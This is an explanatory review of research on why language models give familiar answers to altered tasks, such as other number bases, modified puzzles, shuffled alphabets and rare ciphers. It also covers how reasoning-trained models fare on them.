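The same distinction matters for default-rule errors, such as answering 73 instead of 74 to the base-9 sum 46 + 27. As a piece of text, "73" is hardly more probable than "74". It is much more probable straight after "46 + 27 =". The derivation can cover this case if the input is split into a familiar part and a change:

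P(answer | familiar part, change) ∝ P(change | answer, familiar part) × P(answer | familiar part)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is now the probability of the answer after the familiar wording, and the likelihood measures how well the answer fits the change. If a model accounts for the change only roughly, the usual answer can end up more probable than the correct one, just as "own" ended up more probable than "owl".

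### The usual answer to an altered question

Some of the earliest systematic evidence of such errors comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In several, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in pretraining. In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In Memo Trap, it asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". People found these tasks easy, and the crowdworkers who checked a sample agreed with every intended answer.

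In Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. In Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than all the GPT-3 models, and worse than chance. These tasks offered only two answers, so any wrong answer had to be the usual one. The results are still informative because accuracy fell below 50%, whereas a model that was merely confused by the instruction would have guessed and been right about half the time.

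Larger models generally compute more exactly, but they also learn the prior better, which could explain why they did worse. In the invented example, likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.001 gave the correct answer a higher score than a rival 200 times as probable under the prior. If the larger model has also learned that the rival is 2,000 times as probable, the rival again scores higher, 2.0 to 0.99. McKenzie and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes some inverse scaling to wrong answers that are more probable as text than the right ones.

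*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that accuracy on six of the eleven tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in large enough models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran most of the tasks on reasoning models and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made little difference, and that it helped every model on Resisting Correction.

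Famous puzzles provide a harder test, because a model may have seen the whole solution many times. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

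GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles and 20% of the altered ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 87% to 60%, and its successor o3 from 88% to 74%. The altered puzzles were easier than the originals, so added difficulty is very unlikely to explain these drops, though it might in most comparisons of this kind.

The researchers also read the answers to see what had gone wrong. The solution to the original puzzle was followed almost exactly in 22 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 20 of the 36 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o did this less often, in 31 of 78, but another 32 of its wrong answers contained some misplaced material from the original. Correct answers could also draw on the original solution. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument that proves the original impossible, noticed that the contradiction no longer arose, and correctly answered "yes" without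 seeing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

If resemblance to a famous text causes these errors, new wording should reduce them. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with the same logic in a different setting, such as football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models did better on the new versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o1 from 50% to 59%. The gain for o1 was only about six puzzles and left it below the 77% it scored on the originals, so resemblance may not explain its whole drop. Also, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions, which people then checked, and text written by a language model may be easier for language models to process.

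A more charitable explanation is that someone who sends a famous puzzle with one number changed may well have made a typing mistake, and a helpful assistant might answer the question the person probably meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart, and the question is when they will meet. They drive towards each other in the original, but in the altered version they drive in opposite directions and never meet.

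On the altered problems, o1's score fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1's from 86% to 23%. Adding a sentence that told the models the problems were correct as written and should be taken literally raised o1's score to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%. Correcting supposed typos therefore explains perhaps a fifth of o1's drop and much less of DeepSeek-R1's. It could explain somewhat more, since one sentence may not be enough to overcome a strong tendency to correct mistakes.

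Some of the altered problems have no solution, and o1 identified these as unsolvable only 14% of the time. That could reflect a separate habit of always giving an answer, because nearly every textbook problem has one. But there were only 32 such problems, and excluding them would raise o1's score to only about 34%. Yan and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, so their figures don't show how many errors were answers to the original problem.

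A model might also give the usual answer because it missed the change. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They had another language model judge, from the opening of each answer, whether the reasoning took account of the altered condition, and they calculated accuracy only for the answers that passed this check.

On their altered puzzles, the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B passed this check 96% of the time, but only 38% of the answers whose reasoning passed were correct. With its reasoning mode switched off, it passed 84% of the time, and 74% of those answers were correct. One puzzle adapts a famous problem about breeding rabbits, whose numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence, by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". A reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and gave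 the usual sequence. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was *not* the Tower of Hanoi as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

In every pair of models in the study, the reasoning version did worse on these puzzles by this measure, though some of the gaps were too small to mean much. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers by reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. The longer text seems to have given these models more chances to return to the familiar problem, rather than making their computation more exact.

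These results call for caution because the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, and a model that repeats a condition at the start may not have understood it. But the rabbit answer is hard to explain as a failure to notice the word "infertile", because the model discusses the word in its reasoning and then changes its meaning.

Not every published puzzle has this effect. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took public logic puzzles and removed clues until several solutions were valid, including the original one. If models had memorised the original solution, they should have favoured it. Three fairly small models were tested, and how often each gave the original solution differed by less than one percentage point from a forecast based on possible search procedures. The models tended to settle on the same solutions as one another, but these were the original ones no more often than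 chance would predict.

The models' exposure to these puzzles in training is unknown, so they may never have learned the solutions. A published puzzle that few people discuss probably appears far less often in training text than one posted on dozens of websites. If limited exposure explains the result, the result fits the frequency account, which predicts default-rule errors only where training has made the usual answer highly probable.

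### Moves that suit the usual rules

When a game's rules are changed, the account predicts that a model's wrong moves will tend to be ones that are common or strong under the usual rules. In chess, after each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White most often plays Nf3, moving a knight to f3. If the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares, White's knights stand on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3 in one move, so a model that continues with the usual Nf3 makes an illegal move.

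The error can also be a legal move that loses. Suppose the rules of tic-tac-toe change so that the first player to complete a line of three loses. A player with two marks in a line should now leave the third square empty, but filling it would win an ordinary game. If the account is right, a model will often fill it anyway, even if it can state the new rule when asked. A player who wanted to win but forgot the new rule would make the same move, so the error alone isn't enough to tell what the model was aiming at.

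The prediction also implies that errors should be most frequent in well-known openings and other positions where one continuation is far more common than the rest. When the usual move is also right under the new rule, the model should do about as well as it does in the ordinary game. If it does badly in those positions too, the changed rule probably disrupts its play more generally.

Both comparisons need a baseline, because some wrong moves would be good under the usual rules by chance. An experimenter can count how many of a model's wrong moves would have been good in the ordinary game, then compare that count with the number expected if the model picked among the wrong moves at random. This test is much more informative for a chess position with thirty legal moves than for a question with two possible answers.

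## Tests that change the rules of a task

Wu and colleagues altered eleven tasks, most of them unrelated to games. The non-game tasks include addition in other number bases, code in an altered programming language, compass directions on a rotated map, and chords on a retuned guitar.

### Checking that the model has understood the change

The prompts that Wu and colleagues wrote follow the notation f_w(x): one part describes the task f and asks about the input x, and the other states the conditions w. The model's answer, h, is the text it finds most probable after reading both:

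h(f, w, x) = the y that maximises P(y | prompt for f and x, prompt for w)

If the task is equally hard under the default and the changed conditions, the researchers attribute a drop in accuracy to overfitting, which here means the model has learned something that works only under the default conditions.

The comprehension check keeps the prompt's description of the conditions, w, but replaces the task, f, with a simpler one whose answers must be able to show which conditions the model is using. For base 9, the model is asked which number comes after a given number. If the given number is 18, the correct answer is 20, because 8 is the highest digit in base 9, while a model still using base 10 would answer 19.

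Half of the 200 questions for each base used numbers that end in the highest digit, like 18 in base 9. The other half used numbers that end in 0, which catches a model that has learned to carry every time. A model that ignored the base would still get the second half right and score 50%. GPT-4's 90% in base 9 is therefore a little less reassuring, since it could have missed a fifth of the questions that depend on the base.

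### Addition in other bases

The researchers drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers for each base. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, using its version of March 2023.

| Base | Steps not requested | Steps requested | Steps and 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
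| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 got almost every sum right in base 10 but fewer than 40% right in base 9. Misunderstanding the base explains only part of this drop. Even if GPT-4 got 20% of its carries wrong and every sum needed two carries, it would still have scored 64%.

Sixteen worked examples, each writing out the addition digit by digit, including the carry, raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% with no change to the model's weights. So GPT-4 could do most of this arithmetic, but the instruction to use base 9 was often not enough to get it to do so. Wu and colleagues point out that the gains were levelling off, and doubt that more examples would close the gap. That is reasonable for base 9, where going from eight examples to sixteen added less than three points, but the same step added more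 than seven in base 11.

The test in the invented programming language, ThonPy, shows a similar drop. ThonPy numbers items from 1 and Python numbers them from 0, so position 4 of "qrstu" is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. GPT-4 passed 90.9% of simple checks like this one. The researchers then asked it what real programs would print, using only the 113 cases where the two languages give different results. When asked to work step by step, it was right 73.5% of the time for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy.

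The cases are the same in both languages, which makes this a closer match than the sums. However, people wrote these programs to do something sensible in Python, and under the new numbering the programs often do something pointless. The researchers removed the descriptions and gave the functions uninformative names, but a model could still recognise a program's purpose from the code and guess its output, which would help only in Python.

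### Common variants and close variants

If training-text frequency explains performance, models should do better on common variants than on rare ones. But a variant can also be easy because it is close to the default, so Wu and colleagues chose number bases to separate the two explanations. Bases 9 and 11 are next to base 10 but rarely used, while programmers often use bases 8 and 16. When the models were not asked to work step by step, all four models tested did better in both base 8 and base 16 than in either base 9 or base 11.

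Bases 8 and 9 are the most informative pair. The procedure is the same, neither base needs letters as extra digits, and base 8 should if anything be slightly harder because it carries more often. Yet after one worked example, GPT-4 scored 97.3% in base 8 and 48.1% in base 9. It is hard to think of an explanation other than greater familiarity with base 8, as with the ciphers that shift letters by 3 and by 2.

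Base 16 is a less convincing case. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.1% in base 16, about the same as in base 11 and below the 14.6% it scored in base 9. Six of the digits in base 16 are letters, and the difficulty they add in longer sums may well cancel out any advantage from the base being common.

The compass task includes another matched pair. The model reads where objects are in a room and gives their coordinates. The default grid has a vertical axis that points down, as in most image-processing software, and the researchers altered it in several ways. Swapping north with south is as hard as swapping east with west, since one is the other turned on its side. GPT-4 scored 98% on the default, 71% with north and south swapped, and 23% with east and west swapped. Swapping north and south produces the upward axis of an ordinary graph, which some plotting software also uses,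 whereas hardly anyone draws maps with east on the left.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 also did better on the north–south swap, but Anthropic's Claude did worse on it, 50% against 71%. Claude's result could reflect different training text or could count against the explanation. PaLM-2 did better with the swap than without it, 95% against 84%, so the researchers may have picked the wrong default for that model.

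For guitar chords, closeness to standard tuning mattered more than how common the tuning was. GPT-4 gave correct finger positions for 42.5% of chords in standard tuning and 25.8% in drop-D, a popular alternative that lowers one string. It scored 24.2% when the researchers retuned a different string to an uncommon note, and 10% when they changed two strings. The popular tuning therefore beat the uncommon one-string tuning by only two chords out of 120, while changing a second string lowered the score by about 14 percentage points.

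Wu and colleagues also found an effect of closeness in logic problems. The models had to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, which doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. But all the models were more accurate when more of the premises were true in the real world. They also did better when the correct verdict matched the truth of the conclusion, as though they were partly judging the conclusion by itself.

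In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of how common a variant is in training text from the effect of how similar it is to the default task, because text about the default task often helps with similar tasks. For example, a guitarist who knows the standard fingerings has to move only one finger when the tuning of one string changes. If models learn procedures from related documents, as the influence study of mathematical questions suggested, text about the default task may also help models with similar variants, and a count of the exact variant would miss that help.

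### Recall and reasoning in the same model

On most tasks, GPT-4 did better than chance on the variant. Its accuracy on the variants also tended to be higher where its accuracy on the default was higher. Chords that were hard in standard tuning were usually hard in the altered tunings, and models that did well on the default version of a task mostly did well on its variants. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some skill carries over from the default to the variants. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, and that ordinary tests are still a useful guide to how well a model will do on a variant.

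The researchers asked GPT-4 for code that draws an object upside down, together with a line that should also be flipped. In several cases, GPT-4 put the line in the right place but left the object, such as a penguin or a house, upright. It did flip other objects, but they lost much of their detail, and one cake was barely recognisable.

In one of the compass tests, the researchers rotated the whole grid by 180 degrees. GPT-4 passed every comprehension check but scored 9%, below the 17% or so expected from guessing. This suggests that it was often giving the usual coordinates, a default-rule error, rather than answering at random.

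Wu and colleagues cite longer sums as further evidence of memorization, arguing that extra complexity should matter little to a model that has memorized the answers. When the numbers went from two digits to four, accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. However, there are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for training text to contain most of the sums, so a model that gets 83% of them right must have some kind of procedure.

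A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 made more mistakes per column in base 9. If it got each column right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, very close to its actual scores. The fit is worse for three-digit sums, where this predicts 24% and GPT-4 scored 32%. GPT-4 may have learned a reliable procedure for base 10, with "carry at ten" built in, rather than a store of remembered sums. That procedure would still be narrow in the researchers' sense.

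### Comparing tasks without a default

The cipher and sorting experiments by McCoy and colleagues support a related claim that does not require treating one version of a task as the default. For example, neither ascending nor descending order is a variant of the other, so a researcher only has to estimate how often each appears in text.

Wu and colleagues have to decide which conditions count as normal, and the compass task shows how that decision can be wrong. They judged which variants are common from general knowledge, such as which axis a plotting library uses, rather than from corpus counts. In some cases they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Their choice of bases is better evidence, because they made it in advance to test whether models do better on more common variants.

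In return, their design reveals more about what the model has learned. A difference in performance between shift 3 and shift 2 shows that frequency matters, but the model could have learned the two shifts as separate skills and had more practice with one. Changing from base 10 to base 9 leaves nearly everything about addition the same, so a large drop in performance suggests that the model's method depends on the base.

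The two views predict different results for a pair of variants that are equally rare but not equally close to the default. A model would do about as well on both if only the frequency of each task mattered, but better on the closer one if its skill at the default carries over more to closer variants. The results for uncommon guitar tunings fit the second prediction, though a chord may simply be harder to work out on a guitar with two altered strings.

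### When the variant is harder

The objection that a variant is harder takes several forms. The simplest is that the questions themselves are harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and base 9 has longer sums. A less obvious difference is that, outside base 10, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. In base 9, this leaves only sums with at least one carry, while about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 10 have none.

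Carries can't explain much of the drop. GPT-4 got 1.8% of the base-10 sums wrong, so even if every mistake fell on a sum with a carry, it got more than 97% of the sums with carries right. Longer answers can't explain much either, because the answers in base 8 are longer still.

A more serious form of the objection is that the variant may require an extra step, such as recalling a tune in its usual key and then transposing it. When asked to name one of the first seven notes of a tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", GPT-4 was right 64.3% of the time in C major and 44.9% in other keys.

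The comprehension check gives a rough idea of how much the second step, transposing, might lower accuracy. GPT-4 could name a given note of the new scale 94.3% of the time. If it transposed as reliably, it would have done both steps correctly about 61% of the time, well above the 45% it scored. But transposing also requires working out the note's position in the old scale. If GPT-4 transposed correctly only 70% of the time, the extra step would account for the entire drop. The experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-4 transposes correctly, so it can't show whether the extra step explains the drop.

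Wu and colleagues reply that the model could have recalled the tune as a pattern of intervals, which would work equally well in any key, so going through C major may itself be a sign of overfitting. But by this standard, musicians who transpose the same way have overfitted too. Overfitting in this sense means starting from what one knows best, and it doesn't imply that the model lacks a general method.

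The same could be true of arithmetic in other bases. A model might convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, which takes more steps and leaves more room for error. A researcher who saw only the final accuracy could not tell these errors from ones caused by a poor grasp of carrying.

Sometimes the bias runs in the opposite direction. To make logic problems with false premises, the researchers replaced some of the words, for example by turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones. A model could undo the replacement and solve the familiar problem instead of reasoning from the false premises. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7% on this task, and the researchers suspect that this shortcut helped.

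No general measure of difficulty exists that would remove these doubts. Matched pairs avoid most of them, so comparing bases 8 and 9 gives better evidence for the frequency account than comparing bases 9 and 10, where the gap is much larger. Researchers can also test people on the variants. If people do no worse on a variant than on the original, it probably isn't much harder in itself, though something easy for a person may still be hard for a language model.

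### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers have debated difficulty most extensively for letter-string analogies. In a typical problem, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

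Letter-string analogy problems appear on a number of web pages, and the alphabet is very common in text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore gave GPT-3 a shuffled alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a*. They also changed letters by two places in this alphabet instead of one, so that *x y l k* becomes *x y l b* and *t n j r* should become *t n j a*. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before on the other two, which required it to delete a repeated letter or put given letters in order. The answers to those two types contain only letters already in the problem.

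Shuffling the alphabet doesn't explain the whole drop in GPT-3's accuracy in this experiment, because making the changes span two letters lowered accuracy on most types even with the ordinary alphabet. The comprehension checks were also weak. Hodel and West required GPT-3 to keep at least 30% of its original accuracy on simpler versions, and with the shuffled alphabet it fell short of that on one type.

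The original researchers responded in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count to find each letter's position, and that language models count badly. On this view, GPT-3 failed at an incidental part of the task, and its ability to see analogies was intact. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It usually wrote code, unprompted, to look up each letter's position.

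With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with a change of one letter and 30 of 60 with a change of two. These scores were not significantly different from people's and were much better than those of GPT-4 without code. It did as well on an alphabet invented for the test, so it can't have been remembering published answers. In one group of ten problems, it had to extend a sequence by a jump of two letters. It got nine wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the jump, which also fits the counting explanation.

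However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write as much as it liked and typically reasoned at length before and after running the program. On rare ciphers, GPT-4 was a good deal more accurate when it wrote out its steps, even without code. A third condition, with written steps but no code, would have shown how much of the gain came from counting.

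Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the premise that these problems require counting. One can find what follows a letter by locating it in the alphabet printed in the prompt and reading the next one, without knowing that *b*, for example, is the sixth letter. They had already tested models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in alphabets made of symbols. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when the letters involved had been moved.

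Their own problems used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while all three GPT models got worse, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

This answer is good for problems where the change is a single letter, since GPT-4 could evidently find the next letter when asked. It is weaker for problems that span two letters, which require a little counting, and it doesn't explain why code helped so much. Finding the next letter when asked is also easier than noticing that the problem requires it.

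The counting explanation is compatible with the frequency account. GPT-4 didn't need code for the ordinary alphabet, because it has seen those letters in that order very often. It has to count, or look letters up, only because the new order is unfamiliar. The transposed melody is a similar case. Webb and colleagues do challenge the stronger conclusion that a model that fails here can't reason by analogy.

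Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop on digit matrices, where counting is a much less likely cause. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank, the answer is 6. The earlier study always put the blank at the bottom right. The table shows the results of moving the blank and of replacing the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
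|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Moving the blank did not make the task harder for people, but it may for a language model. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the next thing in a text, which is the answer only when the blank comes last. Otherwise, the model has to read the whole grid and then work out what belongs in an earlier position.

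A simple version of the frequency account doesn't easily explain the results with symbols. A grid of symbols is surely at least as rare in text as a grid of digits, yet accuracy hardly changed when symbols replaced digits. Most of these problems only require the solver to see which entries are the same, so it doesn't matter what the entries are. The researchers left out problems where the digits count up or down, because symbols have no order. Rarity seems to lower accuracy when it affects something the procedure depends on, such as the order of the alphabet, and not whenever a problem looks unusual.

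### How people do on the variants

Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggested that people might succeed on the variants only with enough time. They explained this using linguists' distinction between competence (what a person is able to do) and performance (what the person does on a given occasion). The letter-string studies tested part of this suggestion.

The 121 students whom Hodel and West tested were about as accurate on simple problems with a shuffled alphabet as on the original problems, though Webb had expected the new problems to be much harder for people as well. But Webb and colleagues found that people did clearly worse when the change spanned two letters. Differences in how the studies recruited and tested people may explain the disagreement. Hodel and West gave every student all the versions, so the students had more practice, whereas Webb and colleagues paid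 separate groups of online volunteers who saw six problems each.

People's advantage also shrank as the problems got harder. Lewis and Mitchell added complications such as reversing the letters or doubling each one. With one complication, people's average fell from 75% to 36%, not far above GPT-4's 27%. On these harder problems people, like GPT-4, did much worse with symbols than with letters. Unfamiliar material does affect people, but they can cope with it when the rest of the problem is easy.

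People and GPT-4 had more similar results on story analogies, where they chose which of two stories has the same pattern of cause and effect as a third. When the researchers reworded the correct story so that its sentences no longer resembled those of the third story, people's accuracy fell from 78% to 70% and GPT-4's from 86% to 72%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those drops is weak evidence that rewording affected GPT-4 more. The order of the choices affected only GPT-4, which was right on all 18 when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second.

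The scoring also calls for some caution, because a letter-string problem can have more than one sensible answer. If *f g h i* becomes *f g h j*, a solver might conclude that the last letter always turns into *j*. By the researchers' counts, 39% of people's errors and 46% of errors by GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule. A lower score therefore partly measures how often a solver prefers a different rule.

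Hodel and West warn against reading too much into the comparison. They point out that adults would beat children on these problems, and no one would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They use the human results only to confirm that their problems are fair, and the results are most useful here for the same purpose. The human results make it unlikely that the simple letter strings and the moved blanks are much harder in themselves, but they don't show what the models were doing instead.

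Later work has extended these tests without resolving the dispute. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs sums in base 10 with sums in bases such as 8, 9, 11 and 16. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one analogy task, while GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama model did worse. The review cautions that this was a single experimental set-up.

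*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3 to GPT-4 as its evidence of a gap between models and people on letter strings. Those models are several generations old. Lewis and Mitchell chose only simple prompts, without asking for a chain of thought, and left reasoning models to later research.

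## Whether training for reasoning removes the effect

The frequency account predicts that training for reasoning will change the results, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however improbable they are as text. On the teleological approach, each training objective shapes the model, so a model trained on two objectives should show the effects of both. It should do better than earlier models on rare tasks, because a procedure that works in every case gets more reward than one that works only in common cases. But it should still do somewhat better on common tasks and probable answers than on rare or improbable ones, because it was first trained to predict the next word.

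The prediction that training for reasoning will improve performance but leave some of the frequency effect is hard to refute. But if it is right, any remaining gap should favor common variants. A reasoning model that made many mistakes, equally often on common and rare variants, would be evidence against it.

### OpenAI's o1 on the 2023 tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 2023 tasks to o1-preview, the version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. They left out the tasks with the most examples because each answer was expensive.

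OpenAI's o1 scored about the same on common and rare variants of five tasks: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear formulas and sorting. The earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare variants. When forming acronyms, for example, o1 got 100% right using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with *i*, so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they compared shift 13 with the rare shift 12, using messages of varying probability. o1 did about equally well on both shifts for the most probable messages, but better at shift 13 for the others. Shift 12 needs no more counting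 than shift 13, so this gap is hard to attribute to difficulty, although moving letters in the wrong direction gives a wrong answer only at shift 12.

Output probability had a large effect even without harder items. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable, while GPT-4's ranged from 13% to 51%. Although o1 was far more accurate overall, the gap between its best and worst scores was no smaller. Training for reasoning seems to have reduced the effect of task rarity more than the effect of output probability.

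### Where the answer's probability gets in

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought, so outside researchers can't see where an improbable answer goes wrong. Models that print their steps give some idea. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, at all 25 shifts. The words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". None of these models is a reasoning model, and the prompt included a worked example of the steps.

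Part of the variation in accuracy was ordinary difficulty. To decode a shift of *n*, a model can move each letter back *n* places or forward 26 − *n*, so the smallest number of moves per letter is

min(n, 26 − n)

Accuracy generally fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A small risk of error in each move would produce this pattern even if rarity had no effect. If that risk were 1%, a model would get a seven-letter word right 81% of the time at shift 3, which takes 21 moves, and 43% of the time at shift 12, which takes 84.

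Accuracy jumped at shift 13, even though that shift needs the most moves. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorization, because shift 13 is the most common in text. In a regression on GPT-4's answers, the number of moves, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a clear effect.

They also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote down with the word it finally gave. The table shows counts out of 100 words.

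| Shift and type of word | All letters right | Final word right | Letters wrong, word right | Letters right, word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

The written letters were about as accurate for improbable words as for probable ones. The big difference came in the last step, when GPT-4 put the letters together. With probable words it often wrote down some wrong letters and still gave the right word. With improbable words at shift 4, it got every letter right 21 times and then gave a different word in 14 of them, much as someone might read S, T, A, Z and say "stay". (Prabhakar and colleagues state that, across shifts, the letters generally gave better accuracy than the final words. That holds in only one of these four rows.)

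GPT-4 wrote fewer correct sets of letters at shift 13 than at shift 4, but gave more correct words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at a familiar shift, memorization also lets the model go straight from the coded word to the plain one, which can make up for errors in the steps.

GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. But it needed to write the results down. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but print only an asterisk, it did about as badly as when it answered directly.

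Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning steps more exact and still leave its final answer open to the effect of text frequency, because the model produces that answer by predicting text. McCoy and colleagues think this may explain the remaining effect in o1. They add that a model choosing between several lines of thought might favour the one whose answer looks more plausible. They mention having the model run code as one remedy, because running code doesn't depend on probability.

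### Accuracy in later reasoning models

No one seems to have published a full repeat of the o1 test on newer reasoning models, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from other tasks. The results on the altered famous puzzles described earlier are among the more encouraging, because o3's accuracy dropped about half as much as o1's.

*CipherBank* (2025) is the closest to the original experiments. It tested chat models and reasoning models on several kinds of cipher. The models generally decoded quotations from Shakespeare and similar text better than records of the kind people actually encrypt. This is consistent with an effect of output probability, but the models could also have recognized the quotations, since a few decoded letters may be enough to identify a famous line.

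A test of counterfactual rules found larger drops. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on questions that stated a rule contradicting known facts. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The researchers found the models reciting the known fact in their chains of thought. The problem can therefore survive the training, but the test did not compare the models with versions that lacked it, so whether the training made the problem smaller or larger is unknown. Jang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on their altered puzzles, could not tell which part of the reinforcement learning was responsible.

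The widest gap is in programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which work on a strip of memory cells, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and the prompt included documentation for the language.

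The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, where a program is a two-dimensional grid. It had up to five attempts and received error messages from the interpreter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Python has between 340 and 60,000 times as many public repositories on GitHub as these languages, so the frequency account predicts a drop. But a strange language is harder to program in, whoever is doing it. The five languages can be compared with each other to see which matters more:

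| Language | Repositories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

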